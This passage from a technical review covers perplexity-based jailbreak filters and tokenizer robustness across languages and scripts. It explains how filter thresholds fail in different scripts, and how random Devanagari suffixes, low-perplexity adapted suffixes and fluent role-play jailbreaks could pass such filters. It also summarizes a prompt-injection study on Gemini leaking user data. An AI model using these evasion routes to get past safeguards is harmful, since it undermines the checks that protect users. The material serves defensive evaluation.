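If a translation has $f$ times as many tokens as the English original and $g$ times the total negative log-likelihood, its log-perplexity is $g/f$ times the original's. Perplexity therefore rises if $g$ is larger than $f$ and falls if it is smaller. For Hindi with GPT-2's tokenizer, $f$ is about 7.5. If an English sentence has a perplexity of 55, its Hindi translation would need 7.5 times the total negative log-likelihood to have the same perplexity, and about 13 times to reach 1,000.

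Suppose a model has learned only that Devanagari characters tend to follow other Devanagari characters, and assigns equal probability to all 128 code points in Unicode's main Devanagari block. Each code point then has a surprisal of $\ln 128$, or 4.85 nats, whether the text is a polite question or random characters. The perplexity therefore depends only on how many tokens the tokenizer produces per code point. The table gives the perplexity for Devanagari and for the main block of Chinese characters, which has 20,992 code points.

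| Tokens per character | Devanagari | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 20,992 |
| 2 | 11 | 145 |
| 3 | 5 | 28 |

With a threshold of 1,000, this model would block all Chinese text if each character were one token, but none if each were two or three tokens. It would never block Devanagari text. An evaluator who tested only benign Hindi prompts would therefore measure a false positive rate of zero and miss that a suffix of random Devanagari characters would also pass.

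Real scoring models predict text better than this one, so they give benign text a lower score. Their predictions can still be worse than equal guessing if they put most of their probability on English words and the text continues in another language.

Fragmentation also affects whether a filter detects an ordinary ASCII suffix. Suppose an English request has 15 tokens at 4 nats each, and the suffix has 20 tokens at 9.5 nats each. The whole prompt averages 7.1 nats and scores about 1,270, above the threshold. If the request is in Hindi and takes 112 tokens at 1.5 nats each, the average falls to 2.7 nats and the score to about 15, because the request's many low-loss tokens lower the average even though the suffix is the same. A windowed filter avoids this because the chunks at the end of the prompt contain only suffix tokens.

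Script also affects windowed filters, however. Under OpenAI's earlier tokenizer, a window of 10 tokens covers only about two words of Hindi. A Hindi prompt also contains more windows than its English translation, and the filter blocks the prompt if any window fails. If each window independently has a 99.9% chance of passing, a prompt with 12 windows has a 1.2% chance of being blocked, and a prompt with 48 has a 4.7% chance.

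### Dividing by bytes or characters

One possible fix is to divide the total nats by something that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. We searched for a published filter that does this and found none, but the greeting's counts show how it would work. For comparison, the table assumes that each version of the greeting totals exactly 120 nats.

| Score | English | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, earlier tokenizer | 85 | 34 | 3.8 |
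| Perplexity, GPT-4o tokenizer | 148 | 148 | 48 |
| Nats per byte | 1.46 | 1.43 | 0.55 |
| Nats per code point | 1.46 | 3.53 | 1.38 |

Perplexity per token varies most. The Hindi score changes by a factor of more than 12 between the two tokenizers, although the text and its total negative log-probability are the same. The three languages' scores are much closer together with the newer tokenizer, so a filter built on a recent multilingual model may have less of this problem than one built on GPT-2.

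A score in nats per byte doesn't depend on the number of tokens, but it does depend on how UTF-8 encodes the text. The first two of a Devanagari character's three bytes are nearly the same for every character in the block. Once a model has learned this, those bytes add almost nothing to the total loss, so they lower the average. English and Chinese get similar values here only because the Chinese version has fewer characters and each takes more bytes.

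Measuring nats per code point removes the effect of UTF-8 and brings Hindi's score close to English's. Chinese still scores about two and a half times as high as English because a Chinese character carries more information than a letter. Hindi's score also depends on what counts as a character, since it is 1.38 nats per code point but 2.0 per grapheme cluster.

None of these divisions changes the total. If the scoring model predicts Hindi poorly, the Hindi greeting might total 300 nats instead of 120, making its per-byte or per-character score two and a half times as high. The total can also depend on the tokenizer, because a model learns probabilities for particular tokens. Dividing by bytes or characters can make scores from different tokenizers easier to compare, but a defender would still need to know how benign prompts score in each language.

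### Where the thresholds come from

NVIDIA publishes a toolkit for adding safety checks to chatbots. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* documents a filter that blocks a prompt if its beginning or end has a perplexity above 1,845.65. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* identifies the scoring model as GPT-2 Large. NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among 50 GCG prompts, so the filter catches 49 of them. It blocks 0.04% of the harmless prompts in NVIDIA's own dataset.

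The documentation restricts the filter to English and warns of "significantly more false positives on non-English text", but gives no rate. The filter also examines only prompts with more than 20 words, counting each string between spaces as a word. A long paragraph of Chinese or Thai may contain only a few such strings, so the filter is more likely to skip text in these languages than to produce false positives on it.

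The only measured rates across languages come from a much simpler scoring model. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) uses a bigram model, which estimates each token's probability from the token before it. The estimates come from counts of token pairs in the English text of Dolma, an open training dataset, split with Llama 2's tokenizer. The threshold of 38,276 lets 99.9% of natural eight-token windows pass.

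The study translated 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and counted how many the filter rejected. The requests contained no adversarial strings. Because the requests are harmful, the results are not strictly false positive rates, but a perplexity filter doesn't measure harmfulness, so it should reject harmless requests in the same style at similar rates.

| Language | Script | Rejected |
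|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 0.3% |
| Finnish | Latin | 68.7% |
| Hungarian | Latin | 60.3% |
| French | Latin | 37.7% |
| Turkish | Latin | 17.3% |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 1.0% |
| Japanese | Japanese | 0.3% |
| Korean | Hangul | 0% |
| Chinese | Han | 0% |

The study attributes the differences between languages to morphology (how much a language builds into a single word with endings and other additions), but script divides the results more cleanly. The filter rejected at least 17% of requests in every Latin-script language other than English, and at most 1% in every other script. Morphology fits the results for Finnish and Hungarian, but Korean also builds long words from many parts and had no rejections, while French has far fewer endings than Turkish and had twice as many rejections.

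The size of the threshold may explain this. Llama 2's tokenizer has 32,000 tokens, so guessing among them at random would give a perplexity of 32,000, which is below the threshold of 38,276. The filter therefore rejects a window only if the model gives its tokens, on average, a lower probability than random guessing would. This can easily happen in French, because French words consist of Latin-letter tokens that are also common in English, where different tokens follow them. Korean and Chinese tokens are rare in an English corpus, so the model has few counts for what follows them. A common way of handling such gaps is to fall back to something close to a random guess, which passes the filter.

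If this explanation is right, a random string of Korean syllables would probably pass the filter too. The 0% false alarm rate for Korean and Chinese would then be a sign that the filter doesn't work in those scripts. The study didn't report detection rates for suffixes in these scripts, so this remains a prediction. The result also may not hold for GPT-2 or a modern model, which use much more context than one preceding token.

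In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested a perplexity filter on emails with hidden instructions that try to make Gemini leak a user's private data. They chose the threshold more directly, by scoring harmless emails and setting it to produce a given false positive rate. At a rate of 1% or less, the filter detected 75% of Beam Search attacks, which are gibberish, on Gemini 1.5 Flash and about 69% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. A window of 20 tokens worked best in their data, twice the length that Jain and colleagues chose.

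Choosing the false positive rate first is sensible because it tells a defender what share of honest users' text will be wrongly flagged. But the 1% applies only to text like the calibration emails. Shi and colleagues don't state the emails' language, but it was probably English, because the tool they used to rate the quality of email summaries covered English. They warn that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally score high and may need different settings. Other languages may need them too, and the Finnish result suggests how large the error can be.

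### Romanized and mixed-language prompts

Many people write Hindi or Arabic in Latin letters, or switch between two languages within a sentence. Searches found no measured false positive rate for either kind of prompt with any perplexity filter. The closest recent work, *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026), instead tests a filter based on meaning, using English prompts translated into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. It focuses on detection at false positive rates of 1% or less. A perplexity filter could be tested the same way, although machine translations differ from what people type.

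The logarithm of a mixed prompt's perplexity is the average of the log perplexities of its parts, weighted by their token counts. Suppose a message is half English, with 10 tokens at 4 nats each, and half Hindi. In Devanagari, the Hindi half might take 60 tokens at 1.5 nats each, giving the whole message a perplexity of about 6. In Latin letters, it might take 20 tokens at 8 nats each, raising the perplexity to about 790. These nat values are invented but plausible for a scoring model trained on English. They illustrate how a user's choice of script could determine whether a harmless message comes near the threshold.

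For such a filter, romanized Hindi is probably closer to Finnish than to Chinese, because it combines familiar Latin tokens in unfamiliar ways. It would probably cause more false positives than Hindi in Devanagari. A windowed filter might add to them, since the first tokens after a language switch are likely to be the least probable in the prompt. These predictions need testing, because the formula can't determine how many nats a particular model will assign to the text.

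### Limits that apply in English too

Some failures are unrelated to script, but a study of other languages could easily mistake them for script effects. Typos, for example, can raise perplexity sharply. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports a GPT-2 perplexity of about 137 for "This film is good" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". The extra letter is enough to push this short English sentence past Alon and Kamfonas's threshold.

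Fluent attacks are a more serious limit on perplexity filters. Alon and Kamfonas's classifier caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreak prompts in its test set. In 2026, Pratap and colleagues tested a windowed filter on their 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, using six target models and five thresholds. The filter flagged none of the 3,000 resulting records, and all 346 successful jailbreaks passed. Although the records contain only 100 distinct texts, the result is expected, because a role-play scenario in ordinary English isn't improbable text. Shi and colleagues likewise detected none of the attacks that two other methods generated in readable prose.

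Attackers can also adapt gibberish to the filter. Jain and colleagues (2023) added low perplexity to the goals of the GCG search. The resulting prompts almost always passed the plain filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one, and pushing perplexity lower made the attack ineffective. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) tested a filter based on perplexity and length on three models trained never to write the word "purple". The filter stopped every ordinary suffix, but against adapted inputs the models avoided the word in only 0% to 24% of cases. Almost all the adapted inputs had lower perplexity than any natural prompt, so no threshold could have blocked them without also blocking the natural prompts.

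Results can also change between model versions. On Gemini 2.0, Shi and colleagues report a 97.8% success rate for Beam Search with the perplexity filter in place, even though the attack had not been adapted to the filter. A Hindi attack that gets past a perplexity filter is therefore evidence of a script effect only if the filter stops the same attack in English.

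## Experiments that change only the tokenizer

Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are released models of similar size with different tokenizers. Altıntaş and colleagues gave both the same easy questions, first in normal spelling and then with typos, unusual characters and other changes. Qwen lost 11% of its accuracy on the changed questions, and Llama lost 19%. The team also trained two models that differed only in having Qwen's or Llama's tokenizer, and each lost 26%. The gap between the released models therefore probably comes from something other than their tokenizers, such as their training data, how long they were trained, or Qwen's developers having trained its smaller models partly to imitate larger ones.

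### How TokSuite keeps everything else the same

The two matched models belong to TokSuite, a set of 14 models and about 5,000 test items presented at ICML 2026. Each model has about one billion parameters, not counting the table that turns tokens into vectors. If two models' tokenizers share a token, both models start training with the same vector for it. All 14 models train on about 100 billion tokens from the same sequence of documents, with 40 billion tokens in English and 15 billion each in Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi.

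The experiments use existing tokenizers, ranging from ByT5's, which treats each byte separately and has 259 tokens, to those of Gemma 2 and XGLM, which have about 256,000. TokenMonster has 32,000 tokens, all learned from English. Most tokenizers fix each split as they go, but TokenMonster looks ahead in the text and revises its splits.

Because the models train on the same number of tokens, they see different amounts of text. The model with ByT5's tokenizer trained on 100 gigabytes, and the one with XGLM's trained on 477. Altıntaş and colleagues argue that the models are comparably well trained because their losses per byte of text converged to similar values. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show why this check is weak. Loss per byte is the number of tokens per byte multiplied by the loss per token. A larger vocabulary lowers the first and raises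 the second, and the two effects don't cancel. Even for an untrained model that gives every token the same probability, loss per byte depends on the tokenizer, and on English web text it is lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000. Models can therefore have similar losses per byte without being equally well trained. A perplexity filter that divides by bytes would have the same problem.

The test starts from 40 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is or how many days are in a week. Native speakers translated them from English into the other four languages and wrote altered versions with the mistakes and variations that real users produce. Smaller sets cover arithmetic and science. The model chooses among a few possible answers, usually four. Most of the alterations are in the question.

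Results are relative drops in accuracy, so a model that falls from 95% to 81% has a drop of 0.15. Because the team picked questions that nearly all the models answered correctly, almost any rewording is likely to lower the score a little. Rephrasing an English question without adding errors produced an average drop of 0.08, a useful baseline for the figures below.

### One misplaced space in Turkish

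"Gün sayısı" is Turkish for "number of days". Someone who hits the space bar one letter late types "güns ayısı".

| Tokenizer | gün sayısı | güns ayısı |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | gün + sayısı | gü + ns + ay + ısı |
| GPT-4o | g + ün + say + ısı | gün + s + ay + ısı |
| ByT5 | 13 single bytes | the same 13 bytes, two of them swapped |

Llama's tokenizer splits the correct phrase into two tokens, one for each word. The error replaces both with four others, including "ay", the Turkish word for "month". GPT-4o's tokenizer produces four tokens either way, but "gün" ("day") is a single token with the error and two tokens without it. ByT5 receives nearly the same sequence in both cases.

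A tokenizer can also split a misspelled word more sensibly than the correct spelling. "Saatteki" means "in the hour", from "saat" ("hour"). Gemma 2's tokenizer splits the correct form into "sa", "atte" and "ki", but splits the common misspelling "saatdeki" into "saat", "de" and "ki", which are the word's real parts.

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured how many tokens an edit alters in English text across five families of tokenizer. Changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting a whole word altered 1.0 to 1.7. They also compared nine released models that turn sentences into vectors. Deleting words degraded the models almost identically, with a spread of 2.2% around the average. Changing characters produced a spread of 14.2%, which fell to 5.6% and 8.6% within two groups whose models shared a tokenizer. The number of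 altered tokens doesn't explain everything, because deleting a word moved a sentence's vector about three times as far as misspelling one when both edits altered the same number of tokens.

When SmoothLLM or a similar defense changes 10% of the characters in the same English prompt for two models, it disturbs one model's input more than the other's.

### Drops by tokenizer and language

The table gives TokSuite's results for seven of the 14 tokenizers. "Noise" covers typos, keyboard slips, scanning errors, missing spaces, look-alike letters and invisible characters. "Unicode styling" means text in circled, full-width, superscript or similarly decorated letters.

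| Tokenizer | Accuracy before changes | Noise, English | Noise, other languages | Unicode styling | Average drop, all categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 76% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| ByT5 | 80% | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| XGLM | 86% | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 | 87% | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Qwen 3 | 88% | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
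| Tekken (Mistral) | 85% | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| All 14 | 84% | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

Noise tends to do more damage outside English, but script doesn't seem to be the reason. Tests of keyboard slips in all five languages gave average drops of 0.18 in English and Italian, 0.19 in Chinese, 0.24 in Turkish and 0.26 in Farsi. Turkish, which uses Latin letters, was close to Farsi, which uses Arabic script, and Chinese was close to English. The comparison is imperfect because a slip in Chinese replaces a whole character with one that sounds similar or is typed with nearby keys, and because English had more than twice as much training data as any other language.

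Unicode styling is the only category where a single tokenizer feature clearly decides the result. XGLM's tokenizer applies NFKC, which removes most of the styling but also erases distinctions that some text needs. Without NFKC, a drop of 0.53 takes English accuracy from 95% to about 45%, compared with 25% for guessing among four answers. NFKC can't restore upside-down letters, which TokSuite scores separately, and XGLM's drop on those was 0.87, the worst of all 14 tokenizers. Apart from Unicode styling, XGLM's average drop is 0.23, the same as Llama's, so its good overall result comes entirely from NFKC.

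The appendix gives separate results for particular characters and spellings. Homoglyphs here are Cyrillic or other letters that look like Latin ones. Pinyin is Chinese written in Latin letters, and the Farsi vowel marks are optional signs that everyday text omits.

| Tokenizer | Homoglyphs, English | Invisible characters, Farsi | Invisible characters, Chinese | Pinyin without tone marks | Pinyin with tone marks | Farsi vowel marks |
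|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| ByT5 | 0.06 | 0.32 | −0.11 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| TokenMonster | 0.09 | 0.18 | −0.06 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Aya | 0.28 | 0.23 | −0.14 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| All 14 | 0.11 | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.41 |

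Invisible characters reduce performance in Farsi and barely affect it in Chinese. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest this is because Farsi spelling uses some of these characters legitimately, to control whether neighboring letters join. An extra one can therefore look like a different spelling. The apparent gains in Chinese are probably due to chance. The Chinese set has 485 questions across 18 kinds of change, or about 27 each, so ByT5's gain amounts to two or three questions.

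Pinyin is hard for every tokenizer, probably because the training text contained so little of it. The drops for Farsi vowel marks vary much more, from 0.21 for TokenMonster to 0.60 for Llama. All 14 models trained on Farsi from the same source, so the tokenizer has more to do with this difference. Llama's tokenizer splits an average Farsi word into only 1.94 tokens, which means it has learned many whole words and long pieces that a vowel mark in the middle can break. TokenMonster learned only from English and uses 7.74 tokens per word, so it has few long Farsi pieces to break. This can't be the whole explanation, because ByT5 uses about as many tokens (7.72) and its drop is twice as large as TokenMonster's.

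### Robust, or just less accurate to begin with?

TokenMonster has the smallest drops in accuracy but also the lowest accuracy before the text is changed. A model that starts at 76% can fall less far before it reaches the level of guessing. Multiplying each model's baseline accuracy by the fraction that remains after the drop gives a rough accuracy on noisy English questions of 79% for TokenMonster, 77% for ByT5, 80% for Qwen and 85% for Llama. By this estimate, a user who makes typos would get the most correct answers from the model with Llama's tokenizer, even though its relative drop is 50% larger than TokenMonster's.

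The team also tried a method that computes a model's probabilities byte by byte without retraining it. On Gemma 2, it cut the average relative drop in accuracy from 0.26 to 0.17, level with TokenMonster, but it also cut baseline accuracy from 86% to 65%. Despite its smaller relative drop, the converted model would therefore answer about 54% of the altered questions correctly, compared with about 64% before the conversion.

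### Tokenizer design against scale

Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokenizer design affects robustness more than model size or length of training. Their main evidence is three models with Llama's tokenizer and 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters. Accuracy before the changes rose with size, from 78% to 87% to 93%, while the average drops in accuracy were 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22.

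Larger models handled noise much better, which the average doesn't show. In languages other than English, the drop was 0.26 for the smallest model, 0.24 for the middle one and 0.14 for the largest. Every tokenizer tested at one billion parameters had a drop of at least 0.18. The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, since retraining the one-billion model from different random starting values gave drops between 0.24 and 0.29. The drop on English noise also shrank, from 0.20 to 0.15 to 0.09, but these figures are less reliable because the seed comparison lists the same one-billion model at 0.09 instead of 0.15. On Unicode styling, larger models did no better, with drops of 0.57, 0.59 and 0.60.

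The second piece of evidence is a rerun that trained four of the models on identical text instead of an equal number of tokens. The average drop across the four barely changed, which the team takes as confirming that the tokenizer matters more than the amount of training. But the differences between the tokenizers nearly disappeared. In the main experiment, the drop was 0.22 for a tokenizer called Comma and 0.26 for Llama, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3. On identical text, all four were between 0.23 and 0.25. Changing only the random starting values had produced a wider range, from 0.24 to 0.27. The rerun left out ByT5 and TokenMonster, whose models had seen the least text and whose robustness most needs explaining.

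Results from released models support the same conclusion. Their average drop was 0.16, compared with 0.24 for TokSuite's own models. Released Qwen 3 models of various sizes had drops between 0.11 and 0.17, while the TokSuite model with the same tokenizer had a drop of 0.26. That difference is about as large as the gap between the best and worst tokenizers in TokSuite. Altıntaş and colleagues call the improvement modest and reasonably warn that these models differ in many ways, but the tokenizer is the same in the Qwen 3 comparison, so it can't explain the difference there.

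The claim therefore holds for Unicode styling, where the released XGLM model and its TokSuite counterpart both had a drop of 0.11. For typos and similar noise, using a larger model or training it for longer seems to help at least as much as changing the tokenizer.

### Which part of the tokenizer matters

The 14 tokenizers in TokSuite differ in vocabulary size, algorithm, normalization, splitting rules and training corpus, so its ranking of them can't be attributed to any one of these differences. Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens (2025), in *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*, varied one setting at a time. They trained small BERT-type English models (110 million parameters) using BPE tokenizers that differed in corpus, vocabulary size (from 500 to 128,000) or pre-tokenization rule. Their tests included questions with simulated typos and dialect, and tasks such as deciding whether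 two texts have the same author. The pre-tokenization rule made the most difference. Pre-tokenization is also the step that splits Nepali words at every vowel sign, so it would be a good first setting to vary in an experiment on Devanagari.

*LiteToken* (2026) makes an even smaller change, removing tokens that BPE created only as steps toward longer ones. These tokens rarely occur in ordinary text, so a model learns little about them, but misspellings can produce them. Removing them from the vocabulary of Qwen-3-8B reduced the performance loss on misspelled English questions from 1.78% to 0.82%. The test used misspellings chosen to produce exactly these tokens, so the benefit for ordinary typos is probably smaller.

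### No attacker and no refusals

TokSuite does not measure attack success rates. Its models are base models, which were not trained to refuse requests. It tests them with errors that people make naturally, and the score is the share of harmless questions they answer correctly.

An attacker also doesn't need the average error to work, because they can search for damaging edits and discard the many that do nothing. For example, replacing "week" with "weak" in the question about the number of days made six of the 14 models answer wrongly, although both words are ordinary single tokens.

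It is also unclear whether a robust tokenizer makes a model safer. A model that correctly interprets a misspelled harmful request may refuse it, or may give a more useful harmful answer than a model that misinterprets it. The outcome depends on safety training, so the experiment would have to be repeated with models trained to refuse harmful requests.

### Models that read bytes

If character-level attacks do damage by breaking up tokens, they should do less damage to a model that works on bytes or characters. Tao and colleagues tested this by giving the same additional training to CANINE, a character-level model, and three ordinary token-based models. When 10% of characters were changed, CANINE kept 70% of its score on a test of whether sentences have similar meanings, while the others kept 49% to 55%. When words were deleted, all four performed about equally. The comparison is only partly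 controlled because the models' original training differed.

*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) controls for more variables. It introduces H-Net, which takes in bytes and learns to group them into chunks, and compares it with a model that uses GPT-2's tokenizer, matched for training text and computation. H-Net was more robust on English text, which the paper attributes to avoiding tokenization. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) used altered versions of HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text. It found that byte-level models lost less performance than a Llama 3.2 model when letters were deleted, repeated, spaced out or randomly capitalized.

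Training on altered text narrows the robustness gap between token-based and byte-level models. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) converted a three-billion-parameter Llama model to read bytes, then trained the original and the converted versions on altered HellaSwag questions. After this training, the original had an overall robustness score of 68.7 and the best converted version 69.9. The difference was much larger for text with a space between every letter, where a byte-level version improved from 48.8 to 56.1 and the original stayed at 46.6 after ten passes through the training data.

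Not every byte-level model is robust. Altıntaş and colleagues also tested two released models, the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) and Bolmo, which group bytes into larger units before most of the processing. BLT's drop on noise was 0.06 in English but 0.23 in the other languages. The smaller Bolmo's drop was 0.23 in English, larger than that of any of the 14 TokSuite models.

Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, offer a likely reason. They trained English models from scratch and tested them on manipulating characters, such as inserting a letter into a word. The model that worked on bytes throughout scored 76.6%. The design closest to BLT and Bolmo, which does most of its computation on whole words, scored 54.9%, and the token-based model scored 39.7%. Coping with typos is a different task, but it also depends on how much information the model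 has about the letters in a word.

Byte-level models are slower to train. Edman and Fraser's token-based model trained 3.2 times as fast as their all-byte one. In *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, Maliyawala and Lisal (2026) trained a byte-level and a token-based model on the same ten billion bytes. The byte-level model scored higher on character manipulation (53.7% against 40.0%), but it predicted ordinary text about 5% less well and answered fewer factual questions correctly (7.0% against 16.5%). They trained each model only once and didn't test the models on noisy text.

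Models with ordinary tokenizers already process some languages almost byte by byte. Edman and Fraser cite earlier results in which token-based models scored nearly 100% on character manipulation in Amharic, despite having seen very little of the language. They suggest that the tokenizers had learned almost no merges for Amharic script, so the models were in effect working on bytes. If so, splitting Amharic text into many small tokens, which makes prompts long and expensive, may also make models less sensitive to a changed character in Amharic than in English.

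## Experiments that split the same text into different tokens

A fair comparison of tokenizers requires training a separate model for each one. An experiment that needs less compute uses one trained model and one text, and changes only where the tokens begin and end.

Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, illustrate this with the word "revolution" and a toy vocabulary containing every single letter plus "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". The canonical tokenization is the whole word as one token, but the same vocabulary also allows:

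- re + v + ol + ution
- re + v + o + l + ution
- r + e + v + o + l + u + t + i + o + n

The word has nine valid tokenizations: the whole word as one token, plus eight that come from either keeping or breaking up each of "re", "ol" and "ution". All nine spell the same ten letters, but training normally uses only the canonical one.

A typo changes both the letters and the tokens, so either could cause a wrong answer. These experiments change only how the text is split into tokens, and keep the letters, meaning, vocabulary and model the same. If the answer gets worse, the model must depend on where its tokenizer usually puts the boundaries. The experiments can't show why a model depends on them more in one language than in another.

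Someone typing into a chatbot can't choose how the text is split into tokens, because the service does the tokenizing. Unusual splits matter for people who run a model on their own machines, developers who alter a tokenizer after training, and defenses that retokenize prompts.

### Most English survives

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 English benchmarks, once with the canonical tokens broken up at random and once with every letter as its own token. The table shows the share of normal performance that each model kept.

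| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 93.4%" is for the best of the three models. OLMo did much worse. Its accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell from 85% to 36%, not far above guessing, when each token was a single character.

The models seem to recognize a strangely split word correctly but treat it as misspelled. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 92% of the time when asked to repeat such a word while correcting any typos. Zheng and colleagues then showed it two versions of a word, one misspelled and one spelled correctly but split into letters, and asked which was misspelled. It chose correctly 56% of the time, close to chance.

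This could explain why the tolerance appears only after instruction tuning. A base model also recognizes the words, but it continues them in the style of a text full of mistakes and produces gibberish. Instruction tuning teaches a model to answer fluently however the user writes. In one test, Zheng and colleagues instruction-tuned a model without the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, and the share of common English words in its answers fell from 79% to 7%.

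If this account is right, the model treats both retokenization and character scrambling as bad spelling, so the two are more alike than they look. But the canonical split isn't always the best one. Llama's tokenizer groups the digits of long numbers in threes from the left. Grouping them from the right, as people do with commas, raised the model's accuracy on ten-digit sums from 36.5% to 70.2%.

### Twenty-seven languages

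Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the experiment in 27 languages with six tasks: school mathematics, finding an answer in a passage, and four sets of multiple-choice questions. They retokenized the whole prompt, including the answer options, and averaged the results over five random samples. They measured drops relative to the score with canonical tokens.

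| Model | Average score, canonical | Drop, random split | Drop, single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.7 | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.4 | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B, which is in both studies, lost 12.3% in English with random splits and 23.8% on average here. The comparison is loose because the tasks and sampling differ. Zheng and colleagues only broke canonical tokens into smaller ones, while Ghosh and Jyothi also allowed tokens that cross the usual boundaries. For example, Llama 3's tokenizer splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin". Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, point out that "peng" and "uin" is just as valid a split, and there "peng" crosses the usual boundary after "p".

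Differences within the new study are better evidence. As the splits became finer, Qwen's accuracy stayed close to normal in English but fell considerably in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian. Llama's accuracy fell sharply even in German, French and Portuguese. All of these languages use Latin letters, so script alone can't explain which languages lose the most accuracy.

Ghosh and Jyothi also checked whether the models' internal vector for a sentence was still closest to the vector for its translation. Chinese, Japanese and Korean were affected relatively little, while Thai was the most sensitive language on all three models. Chinese and Thai are both written without spaces between words, so the lack of spaces doesn't determine the result either.

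Larger models' scores fell somewhat less. Between the 4-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, the drop shrank from 21.1% to 16.2% in mathematics and from 14.6% to 10.8% in finding answers. The 4-billion version often failed to follow the required answer format on multiple-choice questions, so its scores there are meaningless.

### Is it the length?

Unusual splits nearly always produce more tokens, so the models might be struggling just because the inputs are longer. To check this, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one multiple-choice test using only splits at most 5% longer than the canonical one.

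| Language | Script | Accuracy, canonical | Accuracy, other split of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 88.0% | 87.9% |
| French | Latin | 80.9% | 81.3% |
| Chinese | Han | 86.9% | 86.7% |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 82.9% | 81.1% |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 66.9% | 62.5% |
| Arabic | Arabic | 78.3% | 73.0% |
| Basque | Latin | 45.6% | 41.1% |
| Hungarian | Latin | 78.9% | 71.1% |

Length isn't the whole explanation, since Hungarian lost almost eight points with hardly any extra tokens. But Ghosh and Jyothi's conclusion that the gap "largely persists" is too strong. Across the 24 languages they list, the average loss is 2.8 points, or 3.6%. The test appears to have used Qwen3 8B, which lost 8.5% on the same questions when the splits could be any length, so more than half of the loss disappeared when the splits were close to canonical length. Length may not be the reason even for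 that part, because such splits probably also keep more of the canonical tokens.

The link between fragmentation and sensitivity is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Ghosh and Jyothi write that languages with more tokens per word are significantly more sensitive, but their regression compares questions within each language and covers only four languages. Each additional token per word cut the odds of a correct answer under a random split by about two thirds in English and about 60% in Chinese, but by only 13% or 14% in Basque and Italian. Basque is one of the most sensitive languages in the study, so one would expect a strong link there if fragmentation were the main cause. They also say that they can't separate the effect of fragmentation from that of the amount of training data.

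### Nine languages with little left to split

Ghosh and Jyothi left nine languages out of the main analysis: Armenian, Bengali, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Nepali, Tamil and Telugu. Qwen's tokenizer already splits text in these languages almost into single characters, so there are few other ways to split it. The pre-tokenization rule that cuts words at vowel signs may explain this for eight of the languages, but not for Armenian, which has an ordinary alphabet.

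An appendix gives results for seven of the nine. The table shows how many valid tokenizations a typical sentence has, and how much accuracy each model lost on multiple-choice questions when the text was split into tokens at random.

| Language | Valid splits, Qwen | Valid splits, Gemma | Loss, Qwen | Loss, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarati | 13 | $10^{60}$ | 3% | 7% |
| Bengali | 3,400 | $10^{64}$ | 9% | 18% |
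| Malayalam | 2 million | $10^{64}$ | 15% | 13% |
| Kannada | $10^{9}$ | $10^{54}$ | 7% | 21% |
| Tamil | $10^{10}$ | $10^{72}$ | 13% | 18% |
| Nepali | $10^{16}$ | $10^{62}$ | 13% | 12% |
| Telugu | $10^{17}$ | $10^{56}$ | 4% | 10% |

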